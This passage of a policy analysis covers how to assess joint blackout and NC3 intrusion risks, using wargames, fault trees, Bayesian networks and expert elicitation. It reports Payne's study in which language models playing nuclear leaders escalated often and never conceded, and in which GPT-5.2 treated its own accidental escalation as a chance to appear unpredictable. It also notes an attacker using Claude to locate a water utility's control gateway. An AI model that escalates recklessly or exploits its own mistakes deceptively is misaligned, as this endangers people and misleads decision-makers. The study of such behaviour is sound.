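The organisers told players who was behind every attack, which they acknowledge was unrealistic. This removed the uncertainty that makes a blackout dangerous in a nuclear crisis. *Defend Forward* describes another infrastructure game, which the Naval War College ran in 2019. It gave separate private briefings to a "Blue State" government and its "Red State" rival. This format would suit a test of misreading because each side can hold information the other lacks.

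The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which is responsible for the reliability of the continent's grid, runs a much larger exercise called GridEx every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. They practised their emergency plans for two days, and senior executives held a discussion exercise on the third.

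*Controlled chaos*, by Minnkota, an electricity cooperative that took part, describes the exercise's scenario. A fictional hostile state, "Crimsonia", spread malware and misinformation during a period of international tension. Utility Dive reports that in one part of the exercise, drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear power station. Utilities said they needed clearer rules on what they may do about drones, because American aviation law treats a drone like any other aircraft and they are reluctant to interfere with one in flight.

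NERC published its lessons from the exercise in March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* summarises one recommendation, that defence sites and the electricity industry in the United States and Canada develop a shared understanding of how much reliability critical defence infrastructure needs and what threatens its power supply. The US government had designated its critical defence facilities six years before the exercise, so the recommendation is further evidence that designation alone didn't give utilities the information they need.

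None of these exercises, as publicly described, made players deal with an attack on power or water and an intrusion into their own NC3 at the same time. GridEx and the Navy game covered attacks on infrastructure, while the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise on AI in NC3 included no power or water failure. The 580-player game came closest, because some teams planned cyberattacks on both the enemy's NC3 and its civilian infrastructure, but no team had to interpret such a combined attack on its own side. Governments may have run a combined exercise in secret.

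### Language models as nuclear-armed leaders

A researcher can run hundreds of games cheaply by replacing human players with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

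On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The paper gives the figure of 95% for two different things. Press reports have given the impression that the models launched nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

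| What the models did | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one side made nuclear signals, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons | All games |
| Both sides made nuclear signals | 95% of games |
| At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | 95% of games |
| At least one side reached the level of strategic nuclear threats or higher | 76% of games |
| A side's action became all-out nuclear war | Three times, once by choice |

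Payne describes the third row as games that "saw tactical nuclear use", so the press reports have some support. But two of the actions above that level, threatening to destroy major cities and issuing a final warning, are only threats. The 95% could therefore include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, and the true share with a nuclear strike may be somewhat lower.

Gemini chose one of the all-out wars. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action and the simulation's accident rule made it more severe. Under this rule, a nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of moving up one to three steps in severity. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident.

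The simulation's accident rule is more relevant to misreading an opponent than its headline numbers are. At least one accident happened in 86% of games, and the opponent saw only the harsher action. Models sometimes tried to take advantage of their own accidents. In one game, GPT-5.2's reasoning described its accident as an opportunity because the other side might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. A human leader might also prefer looking dangerous to admitting a mistake, and an assessor could test this with human players.

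#### Why the models escalated so often

The human teams wrote one plan per crisis, while a game between models could last 40 turns, which gave the models many more chances to escalate. Comparing the 95% for models with the 9% for human teams therefore doesn't show that models are ten times as dangerous as people.

The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect on territory only after one side had reached the level of nuclear use. The models didn't have the numerical scale behind their options, but they had the results of earlier turns and could learn from them.

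Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the researcher told both models that the other side was about to launch a massive nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that followed this instruction would count as escalating, even though it had arguably done what the researcher asked.

Other results are harder to explain by the rules alone. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing badly. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. The median of its most severe actions was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward in games without a deadline, and between threatening cities and giving a final warning in games with one.

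That change in GPT-5.2's behavior may be due partly to higher stakes as well as time pressure, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios, including an expected nuclear attack and the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. A researcher would have to run the same scenario with and without a deadline to separate them.

#### What the simulations can tell an assessor

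The simulations are poor evidence about human leaders. Unlike a leader, a model has no family in the target city and will not have to live with the result. Its training data also includes a great deal of Cold War strategy that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, which Payne suggests may explain some of its choices. The 21 games between three models are closer to repeated tests of three players than to tests of 21 different leaders, so running more games with the same models wouldn't solve this problem.

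In a 2024 study that Payne cites, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

The same results matter more if an official asks a model for advice, as American military staff already do on other subjects. In the invented crisis, an adviser might give a model the reports at 08:00 and ask for options. If the model never suggests a concession, the leader may not hear one until someone in the room thinks of it. If the adviser adds that the leader has ten minutes to decide, the model might suggest harsher options even though nothing about the rival has changed.

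Payne tested models as leaders rather than advisers, so his results can't show how often this would happen. An assessor can test it with the model, settings and instructions that the advisers use. The assessor should change one detail at a time, such as the deadline or the age of the spying software, and run each version many times because a model's answers vary. A separate test with people should then check whether the advice changes their decisions. The assessor needs to repeat both tests when the supplier changes the model, since newer models may behave quite differently from the three in the study.

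### An experiment on misreading

A new wargame could test the part of the invented scenario that none of these studies covers. All teams would start with the same crisis: warships have collided, and both states have put some forces on alert. The organisers would then randomly assign each team to one of four groups:

- *Blackout only*: the nuclear base has lost mains power for an unknown reason.
- *Intrusion only*: staff have found an intruder's software in the warning centre, and all sensors work normally.
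- *Both*: the team receives both reports within a few hours.
- *Neither*: the team receives routine reports from the base and the warning centre.

Every team should get two reports of about the same length, so that the "both" group doesn't react more strongly just because it has more to read. In the other groups, a routine report replaces whichever one is left out. The organisers should omit the forged recording and the moving missile launchers, which would alarm players for reasons unrelated to the question.

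The main outcome is whether teams wrongly conclude that the rival is preparing a nuclear attack. Before any discussion, each player privately estimates the chance of this, from 0 to 100%. The team then discusses the reports and agrees on one estimate. In the script, the rival is not preparing an attack, so the organisers could count any team estimate above 50% as a mistaken judgement. They should fix that cut-off before the first game so that they can't later choose the one that gives the most striking result. In the "neither" group, nothing has failed, so the share of teams above the cut-off shows how many expect an attack simply because they are in a crisis or a wargame.

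Players should give their estimates before choosing an action. The 580-player experiment suggests that beliefs and actions can move in opposite directions. For example, a team that discovers a weakness in its NC3 might become more afraid of an attack but less willing to use nuclear weapons. Recording only launches or only beliefs would miss one of these changes. The organisers should also record whether a team calls the rival, raises its alert level, gives commanders authority to launch, or asks how old the software is.

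Suppose the results looked like this. All the figures in the rest of this example are illustrative.

| Group | Teams that misread the situation |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
| Blackout only | 10% |
| Intrusion only | 14% |
| Both | 40% |

The blackout alone adds 6 percentage points to the baseline of 4%, and the intrusion alone adds 10. If the effects simply added up, 20% of the teams with both reports would misread them. The actual figure is 40%, and separate experiments on each event would miss the extra 20 points.

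Addition is the right comparison for deciding whether a joint assessment is needed, because the harm test works with sums. However, the effects could multiply instead. The blackout makes misreading 2.5 times as common and the intrusion makes it 3.5 times as common, so multiplying would predict 35% for both together, which is close to the result. Multiplication might therefore better describe how people combine evidence.

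An experiment the size of the 580-player game would probably be too small. With 30 teams in each group, the 20-point difference would have a standard error of about 13 points, so chance could easily produce or hide it. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, organisers would need about 96 teams in each group, or nearly 2,000 players in teams of five. Few could recruit that many former officials. Organisers could first run a cheaper version online with individuals, then check whether the same pattern appears in a smaller number of expert teams. Comparing the average estimates, instead of only counting those above 50%, would also make better use of a small sample.

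The organisers can add a limited opponent and still compare the games. If a team calls the rival, a controller gives the same scripted reply that every other team would get, denying the blackout and refusing to discuss the intrusion. All teams should have the same time to decide, since a shorter deadline in one group could change the results.

A team could avoid every misreading by always assuming that no attack is coming, so other teams should play a version in which the rival is preparing a nuclear attack and the reports contain good evidence of it. This would show whether a change to the briefing, such as giving the software's age, helps people tell the two situations apart or just makes them less suspicious of everything.

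The differences between groups would be more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. People who volunteer for a nuclear wargame expect something dramatic to happen, so they may suspect an attack more readily than a real leader would. That expectation matters less when comparing the four groups, as long as it affects them all about equally. But a misreading rate of 40% in the game would be a poor estimate of the chance that a particular president would make the same mistake.

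## Estimating the probability of a joint scenario

Scenarios show how a blackout and an intrusion could lead to a misreading, and wargames show how people might respond, but neither measures how likely the outcome is. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that the US Congress ordered, points out that wargames don't directly give probabilities for what happens in them. An assessor has to combine estimates for separate events, such as the chance of a crisis and the chance of a blackout during it. Researchers have used fault trees and Bayesian networks to do this for parts of the problem.

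### Fault trees and nuclear false alarms

A fault tree links an unwanted event to its causes through two kinds of gate. An event above an AND gate happens only if everything below the gate happens, while an event above an OR gate needs only one of the events below it. For example, a base loses all power if the mains fail AND the generator doesn't run, and the generator doesn't run if it is broken OR has no fuel. The analyst multiplies the probabilities at an AND gate. If the events are linked, each probability must be conditional on the events before it. At an OR gate, the analyst can add the probabilities to get an approximate answer if the events are rare.

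Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used a fault tree to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. The tree follows the American warning procedure:

1. One type of sensor reports a possible missile, and operators hold a conference to investigate.
2. If another type of sensor confirms the report, a higher-level conference assesses the threat.
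3. If confidence is high, a third conference brings in the president, who decides whether to launch.

A mistaken launch therefore requires a confirmed false alarm, its escalation to the president, and a decision to launch. During a crisis, the tree adds another route, in which an alarm from one type of sensor is still unexplained when the leader must decide. American warning staff would have treated an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack, because they feared sabotage. They also gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites or radar, and any two of the three were enough for high confidence. A crisis and one faulty sensor could therefore have satisfied a rule meant to require two sensors. These accounts describe past procedures, and current ones may differ.

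If a type of false alarm happens x times a year, reaches the president with probability p, and then leads to a launch with probability q, it causes an average of x × p × q launches a year. The model adds the rates for all the routes to a launch to get a total, r, and the chance of at least one launch in a year is 1 − e^(−r).

The model also estimates how often staff fail to explain an alarm in time. If they need y minutes on average and the leader has w minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained is e^(−w/y). With illustrative values of 3 minutes for y and 12 for w, the chance is about 2%. If a blackout slowed the checks to an average of 6 minutes, the chance would be about 14%. Barrett and colleagues didn't model blackouts, but an assessor could include them by increasing y.

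| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | The Cuban missile crisis as the one clear case in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Alarms from one type of sensor | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–1983 |
| Alarms confirmed by another type | None in four of the years, two in each of the other three | The same records |
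| Nuclear terrorist attacks | A wide range | A survey of security experts |

No leader has launched on a false alarm, so the probability that one would is the hardest input to estimate. The model starts with every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely, then updates for each case in which a leader held back. After n such cases, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader explicitly considered launching, after Russian warning systems detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, so the formula gives one in three. That figure reflects how little evidence there is, and few people would accept it as a description of how leaders behave.

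The researchers ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range. In the preprint, the average result is a 2% chance of a mistaken launch per year. The median is lower, at 0.9%, because a few very high results pull the average up. The 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. Crises therefore account for about half of the average risk, although they occur in fewer than 3% of years in the model.

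History can't narrow this range much. The model covers 37 years without a mistaken launch, which is good evidence only against an average probability above about 8% a year. At 2% a year, there would still be a 47% chance of no mistaken launch in 37 years.

Barrett and colleagues think some of the model's inputs are probably too high, which would overstate the risk, but the model also leaves out many ways a war could start, which understates it. When they lowered the assumed number of false alarms, the estimated risk fell less than proportionally. This is an artefact of the method, because with fewer past alarms there was less evidence that alarms stop before reaching the president. The alarm records are more than 40 years old, and the American warning command stopped publishing such figures in the mid-1980s.

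The model's main weakness for compound threats is that it treats most events as independent. For instance, it assumes that terrorists wouldn't time an attack to coincide with a crisis, which Barrett and colleagues admit may be wrong. An assessor who treated blackouts and intrusions as independent would ignore their common cause, which is the reason to assess them jointly.

### Bayesian networks and AI-assisted cyberattacks

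A Bayesian network makes it easier to include a common cause. Each event is a point on a diagram, and arrows run to it from the events that affect its probability. In the invented example, arrows run from the crisis to the blackout (A) and to the intrusion or warning fault (B), then from A and B to the leader's misreading. A table gives each event's probability for every combination of the events that point to it.

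The probability of the whole sequence is then:

P(crisis) × P(A|crisis) × P(B|crisis) × P(misreading|A and B)

Analysts usually calculate the probability of a scenario with linked events from a series of conditional probabilities, so that the result reflects the links between the events. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), from the second phase of the National Academies study, uses this method.

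An analyst can also use a network to update an estimate with new information. With the illustrative figures from the earlier twelvefold example, the chance of an intrusion or warning fault is 1% in any year, but 12% in a year when the base has had a blackout. The estimate rises because a crisis is much more likely in a year with a blackout, not because the blackout causes the intrusion or fault.

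In December 2025, SaferAI, a group that works on managing AI risks, applied Bayesian networks to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses a separate network for each of nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In two of the scenarios, skilled attackers enter an infrastructure company's office network, move into its operational technology (OT) and sabotage a small or a large facility.

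Each network estimates yearly harm in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Modest increases in all four factors can greatly increase the total. For example, 10 groups that each make 2 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $4 million of damage per success, cause $4 million of expected harm a year. If AI raises every factor by half, expected harm rises about fivefold, to about $20 million.

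The attacker has to succeed at every step of the attack, such as getting into the network and moving through it. The model therefore calculates the overall chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each given success at the one before.

The researchers began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. They took it from past incidents and industry data, and one specialist reviewed each scenario. To estimate uplift, they used two sets of test tasks as indicators of what an AI model can do:

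- *Cybench*: 40 hacking competition problems, ranked by how quickly the fastest human team solved each one.
- *BountyBench*: 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

Estimators then judged how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all easier ones. Neither set of tasks tests skill with industrial equipment, so it is hard to judge how much AI would help attackers in the two sabotage scenarios.

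The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to make the estimates, and nine agreed. Even one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, required about 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds. For the other scenarios, the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different imaginary experts.

In the ransomware scenario, the AI estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's. The AI estimators also sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, which makes no sense when the imagined model can do both. One human specialist made a similar mistake, estimating that AI would reduce a factor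 to a third of its baseline.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated harm. All four factors contributed, but their importance varied by scenario, and neither unskilled nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. That advice applies especially to the two infrastructure scenarios, because AI estimators produced their uplift figures and a single specialist checked them for implausible values.

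The choice of scenarios also needs updating. The researchers left out attacks on infrastructure by amateurs, reasoning that amateurs generally can't carry them out. The Monterrey attack is a reason to reconsider. Although it failed, the intruder had no OT skills and used Claude to find the gateway to a water utility's control network.

### Setting thresholds with probabilities

AI companies mostly base their cyber thresholds on what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a University of California, Berkeley paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), proposes using Bayesian networks to base them on risk instead. They argue that a good threshold should be clear, quantitative and supported by evidence, and should mark the point where a tolerable risk becomes intolerable. A network could combine test results with evidence about attackers and victims, and analysts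 could update it as new evidence arrives.

One of the more numerical company policies, from the AI company Magic, calls a model's cyber capability critical if, among other things, it makes breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. A tenfold saving might matter little if cost was never what held attackers back, or a great deal if many groups could almost afford an attack already. A threshold based on risk, unlike this one, would have to account for which case applies.

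Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the approach on phishing and don't propose a definitive threshold. Phishing is a sensible first case because it happens often enough to provide data, but that also makes it an easier case than sabotage of a power station.

None of these models covers joint infrastructure and nuclear events. Barrett and colleagues model nuclear false alarms without blackouts or AI. Murray and colleagues model sabotage of infrastructure, but their model ends with an estimate of the harm in dollars. They also model the two infrastructure scenarios in separate networks, so the results don't show how often both kinds of attack would happen in the same crisis. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, doesn't claim that its method works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time. Its example of such a risk is disruption of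 the labour market, and it is unclear whether a cascade from a power grid to a missile-warning centre would also count.

An assessor could still connect the models, using SaferAI's infrastructure scenarios to help estimate the chance of a blackout and Barrett and colleagues' tree to show how an unexplained sensor outage might alarm a leader. The assessor would need a separate estimate of the chance that a leader misreads both events together.

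### Calculating the chance of a misreading

The example in this part is invented, and all its numbers are illustrative. A crisis occurs in 5% of years. Without AI, the chance of a blackout at the base during a crisis, P(A|crisis), is 0.30, and the chance of an intrusion or warning fault, P(B|crisis), is 0.16. AI raises P(A|crisis) to 0.45 and P(B|crisis) to 0.20. The increase for B is smaller because there is no public evidence that AI gets attackers into isolated nuclear systems. In the example, A and B are independent within a crisis.

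The higher figure for A would exceed the limit of 0.40 calculated earlier if blackouts at the base still occurred in only 2% of years. For the higher figure to hold, AI must also raise the share of years with blackouts, to 2.75% if the blackout rate in calm years stays the same.

The probability that the leader misreads the situation is 0.10 after both events, 0.02 after B alone and 0.005 after A alone. The calculation excludes misreadings unrelated to either event.

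| In a crisis year (illustrative) | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Chance of misreading if this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 4.8% | 9% | 10% |
| B only | 11.2% | 11% | 2% |
| A only | 25.2% | 36% | 0.5% |
| Neither | 58.8% | 44% | Not counted |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 0.83% chance of misreading in a crisis year without AI and 1.3% with it. Since crises occur in 5% of years, the illustrative annual probability rises from 0.0415% to 0.065%, or from about once in 2,400 years to once in 1,500. A real report should round these figures, but the extra digits are kept here so that readers can check the arithmetic.

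If two teams assessed the events separately and added their results, they would get a lower answer. The blackout team would multiply the chance of A by 0.005, and the intrusion team would multiply the chance of B by 0.02.

| Illustrative annual chance of misreading | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint assessment | 0.0415% | 0.065% | 57% |
| Sum of separate assessments | 0.0235% | 0.031% | 33% |

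The separate assessments miss about half of the risk with AI. They also underestimate how much AI increases the risk, because neither team would see the rise in how often both events happen together. AI makes each event more likely, so the share of crisis years in which both happen almost doubles, from 4.8% to 9%.

These are probabilities of a misreading, not of nuclear war. If, for illustration, a leader who misread the events ordered a nuclear strike 5% of the time, the annual chance of such a strike would be about 0.003%. There is very little evidence on how often a misreading would lead to a strike, so the assessor should report that probability separately.

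### Testing the key assumption

Most of the gap between the joint and separate assessments depends on the 0.10 chance of misreading after both events. The assessor can change this number without changing the other illustrative figures, including the uplift from AI.

| Chance of misreading after both (illustrative) | Annual chance of misreading | Compared with separate assessments (0.031%) |
|---|---|---|
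| 0.02 | 0.029% | Slightly lower |
| 0.025 | 0.031% | The same |
| 0.10 | 0.065% | About twice as high |
| 0.30 | 0.155% | About five times as high |

The gap disappears at 0.025 because that is the sum of the separate values, 0.02 and 0.005. The separate teams add their estimates, so they have in effect assumed that two alarming reports together are exactly as misleading as the sum of the two alone. In general, the annual gap is:

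P(crisis) × P(A and B|crisis) × (chance of misreading after both − 0.025)

This is the harm test again, with misreading as the harm.

A value of 0.02 would mean that the blackout adds nothing to a leader's alarm about the intrusion. This is possible, and the value could be even lower if, for example, a storm had blacked out the whole region, because the storm might also explain a fault at the warning centre. A value of 0.30 might suit a leader who already expects an attack and has only minutes to decide.

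The assumption that A and B are independent within a crisis matters somewhat less. If every intrusion came with a blackout, perhaps because one attacker planned both, the illustrative annual figure would rise from 0.065% to 0.106%. If the two never coincided, it would fall to 0.031%, the same as in the separate assessments.

The 0.10 also averages over pairs of events hours apart and pairs weeks apart. An assessor with enough information could split "both" into pairs within two days of each other and pairs further apart, and estimate a separate chance of misreading for each.

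### Asking experts for numbers

There is no data on how often leaders misread a blackout and an intrusion, and someone has to judge what a wargame's results mean for real leaders. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get such judgements. The National Academies say it is often all that analysts have for assessing parts of nuclear risk.

For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI used the IDEA procedure (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). For each quantity, specialists gave the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range, along with written reasons. After a discussion led by experienced forecasters, each specialist answered again privately, so nobody had to defend an earlier position in front of the group.

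A probability estimate needs a question narrow enough to answer, such as "In 100 crises like this one, with both reports arriving on the same day, in how many would the leader conclude that a nuclear attack was being prepared?" The question "How dangerous is a combined attack?" is too broad. Different specialists should answer different parts, since a grid engineer can judge how long a blackout would last but has no special knowledge of how presidents think.

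*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, or judging something to be true when it isn't. In a compound threat assessment, this tendency could lead them to see one plan behind unrelated failures. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly, so such training is worth including in the assessment process.

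Near misses cause another kind of error. Booker, in a book on the risk of nuclear war, describes near-miss bias as a combination of overconfidence and availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely events are by how easily they come to mind. One specialist may remember several false alarms that ended well and conclude that the safeguards work, while another may remember the same alarms as narrow escapes. The assessor should ask both which features of the old cases still apply, since governments may have fixed some of the faults.

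An expert's stated uncertainty may not be a good guide either. SaferAI checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. A score of 1 would mean they always did, and the nine specialists' scores were between 0.08 and 0.8. The group could also be wrong, so the score measures whether specialists take disagreement into account, not whether they are accurate.

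The estimate also depends on how the experts' answers are combined. As an illustration, suppose three experts give 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30 for the chance of misreading after both events. The ordinary average is 0.13, which makes the annual chance of misreading with AI 0.08%. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, gives the highest answer less influence. It is 0.078, which lowers the annual chance to 0.055%.

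SaferAI avoids some of this problem by keeping the experts' views separate. Each run of its simulation picks one expert and takes every factor from that person's answers, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together instead of mixing with an optimist's low ones. The results show the whole spread of opinion. In the illustrative case, the assessor would report annual figures of 0.029%, 0.056% and 0.155%, along with each expert's reasons. A reader could see that the experts disagree about leaders, not about the power grid.

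### Whether nuclear risk should have a number

The 2023 National Academies study gives good reasons to distrust any overall figure for the risk of nuclear war. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only cases of nuclear use in war, and they reveal little about how a modern war might begin. Unlike faulty pumps in a power station, adversaries deliberately try to defeat safety systems and adapt when defences change, so their past behaviour may not continue.

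The study lists seven kinds of scenario that could lead to nuclear war, including preemptive attack, escalation, accidents and decisions based on wrong information. They overlap, and an analyst who omits one will report a risk that is too low. Barrett and colleagues' model covers mainly decisions based on wrong information. The study concludes that it is unclear whether an overall risk analysis is relevant to policy, given the uncertainties and decision-makers' different attitudes towards risk.

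*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* notes that even a very low yearly chance of nuclear war makes a catastrophe nearly certain over enough years. Barrett and colleagues' 90% range for the yearly chance of a mistaken launch runs from 0.02% to 7%. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the chance of a mistaken launch over 50 years would be 1% at the bottom of that range and 97% at the top. A government could use a range this wide to justify either inaction or almost any measure.

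A number can also look more reliable than the judgements behind it. An official who sees "0.065%" in a summary may not know that the assessor chose the most important input after talking to a few specialists. The official might have questioned the estimate if it had been written as "unlikely, but we have little evidence".

However, leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove the judgements. Someone who spends money on generators instead of network security has already guessed which matters more. The separate assessments in the invented example also contain an assumption about misreading after both events, and it stays hidden unless someone does the calculation. Two experts who write down 0.02 and 0.30 at least know they disagree, whereas without numbers both might have called the danger "serious".

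The National Academies accept much of this reply. Their study says risk analysis can help with narrower questions, such as whether the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended. It also says relative risks may be more useful to a decision-maker, and easier to communicate, than absolute ones. Scouras similarly concludes in *Reflections*, a chapter in the same book as Booker's, that case studies, expert judgement, probabilistic analysis and complex systems theory each contribute something, but none is enough by itself.

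Comparisons between options can be valid even when the absolute estimates are unreliable. Barrett and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the risk. One is to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which gives leaders more time to decide. The other is to lower the alert level of nuclear forces half of the time.

| Median annual chance of a mistaken launch | Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | Leaders would believe one only in a crisis |
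|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Both countries lower alert levels half of the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The starting risk is three times as high under one assumption as under the other, but moving the submarines ranks first under both. It also ranks first if only one country acts. The ranking still depends on the model, which assumes that each side believes the other has moved its submarines. Comparing the results under the two assumptions wouldn't reveal an error that affects both.

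The invented example also gives a ranking that doesn't depend on its most doubtful number, the chance of misreading after both events. With AI uplift, the illustrative annual chance of misreading would be 0.02% if nobody could ever cut the base's power (A) and 0.011% if nobody could ever interfere with the warning system (B), so eliminating B would reduce the risk more. This holds whether the disputed chance is 0.02 or 0.30, because eliminating either event means the two can't happen together. Changing the frequency of crises wouldn't alter the order either, because it multiplies both results by the same amount.

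The order could change if the experts misjudged how often a single event would mislead the leader. If a blackout alone misled the leader 1% of the time instead of 0.5%, eliminating either event would leave almost the same risk. An assessor should therefore report how much each input would have to change to alter the recommendation, because an official can question that more easily than a probability of 0.065%.

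## Comparing safeguards and reviewing the assessment

No real safeguard would prevent all blackouts or intrusions, so it is more useful to compare what happens when a safeguard halves one of the probabilities in the model. The table starts from the invented country's annual risk of 0.065% with AI uplift, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Change to the model (illustrative) | Annual chance of misreading | Reduction in percentage points |
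|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.065% | – |
| Halve the chance of a blackout in a crisis, P(A) | 0.0425% | 0.0225 |
| Halve the chance of an intrusion or warning fault in a crisis, P(B) | 0.038% | 0.027 |
| Halve the chance of misreading in every case | 0.0325% | 0.0325 |

Halving the blackouts helps less than halving the intrusions. A safeguard that prevents one may still leave the leader facing the other, and the leader misreads an intrusion alone 2% of the time but a blackout alone only 0.5% of the time.

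As before, the disputed chance of misreading after both events doesn't affect the ranking. However, the last row ranks first partly because it changes three numbers in the model, while each of the others changes only one.

The three reductions add up to 0.082 percentage points, which is more than the whole risk, but making all three changes together would still leave a risk of 0.012%. If three agencies each claimed the full reduction from their own safeguard, a reader could wrongly conclude that no risk remained.

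### What could change the ranking

Halving one probability may cost far more than halving another. Suppose, again for illustration, that halving the probability costs $20 million for blackouts, $60 million for intrusions and $40 million for misreading. The blackout measure then gives the largest reduction per dollar, although it came last in the table. With $60 million, a government could buy both the blackout and misreading measures and lower the annual risk to 0.021%, or buy the intrusion measure alone and lower it to 0.038%.

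A safeguard might also fail. Suppose the measure against misreading is a hotline, and there is a 50% chance that the rival answers and says something useful. Its average reduction then falls to 0.016 points, less than that of either other measure. If the other two measures were certain to work, the hotline would need at least a 69% chance of success to beat the blackout measure and 83% to beat the intrusion measure.

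Some safeguards are worth having for reasons unrelated to these threats. Generators keep a base running through winter storms, which are much more common than nuclear crises, so a government might sensibly buy them even if they ranked last in this comparison.

### Backup power and manual operation

Longer-lasting backup power doesn't lower P(A), because A is the loss of mains power and a generator doesn't prevent that. In the main scenario, the base's generators start and the leader is alarmed anyway. To lower P(A), the grid company has to keep attackers out of the systems that control its substations. Practice in manual operation also lowers P(A), but only if the assessor counts only outages above a certain length, because running equipment by hand brings the power back sooner.

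Backup supplies matter more if the outage lasts for days. In the water variant, running the water plant by hand uses its fuel faster than the automatic controls would, so the warning centre runs out of cooling water after 92 hours instead of 108. A tank that lasted 58 hours instead of 48 would prevent the resulting gaps in missile warning. If such measures lowered the chance of misreading after both events from 0.10 to 0.08, the annual figure would fall from 0.065% to 0.056%. All of these numbers are illustrative.

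Backup is difficult mainly because the armed forces don't own much of what they depend on. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) lists the electric grid among the outside dependencies that directly affect nuclear systems but that defence officials don't control. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and drew on a study group of former officials, military leaders and technical experts. The Pentagon's standards for power at bases don't oblige a town's water company to buy a bigger fuel tank, so someone would have to pay the company or pass a law.

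Manual operation requires staff who know how to run the plant without the automatic controls, and they have to practise on equipment that is serving customers.

### Separating and checking warning data

Separating a warning network from other systems lowers P(B) because it gives an intruder fewer ways in. Checking the network's data independently makes the leader less likely to misread an intrusion, but doesn't prevent one.

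Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer assume that an attacker may already be inside any nuclear system with digital parts. They therefore recommend variety, so that one flaw can't disable several systems at once. Their suggestions include keeping some non-digital equipment, buying from several suppliers, simplifying systems and testing components more often.

The historical cases were accidental faults, but they show why checking matters. In 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning systems show missiles heading for the United States, and staff identified the false alarm in the few minutes available. In 2010, a hardware failure cut contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. An attacker might be able to cause either effect deliberately, and would probably try to make the fault harder to recognise.

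Separation is expensive because a country has to build and run two systems instead of one. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer add that it would take sustained effort to make sure no unintended connections remained. As Schneider argued, separation could also make a planned attack more attractive if the nuclear network relied on a few hubs.

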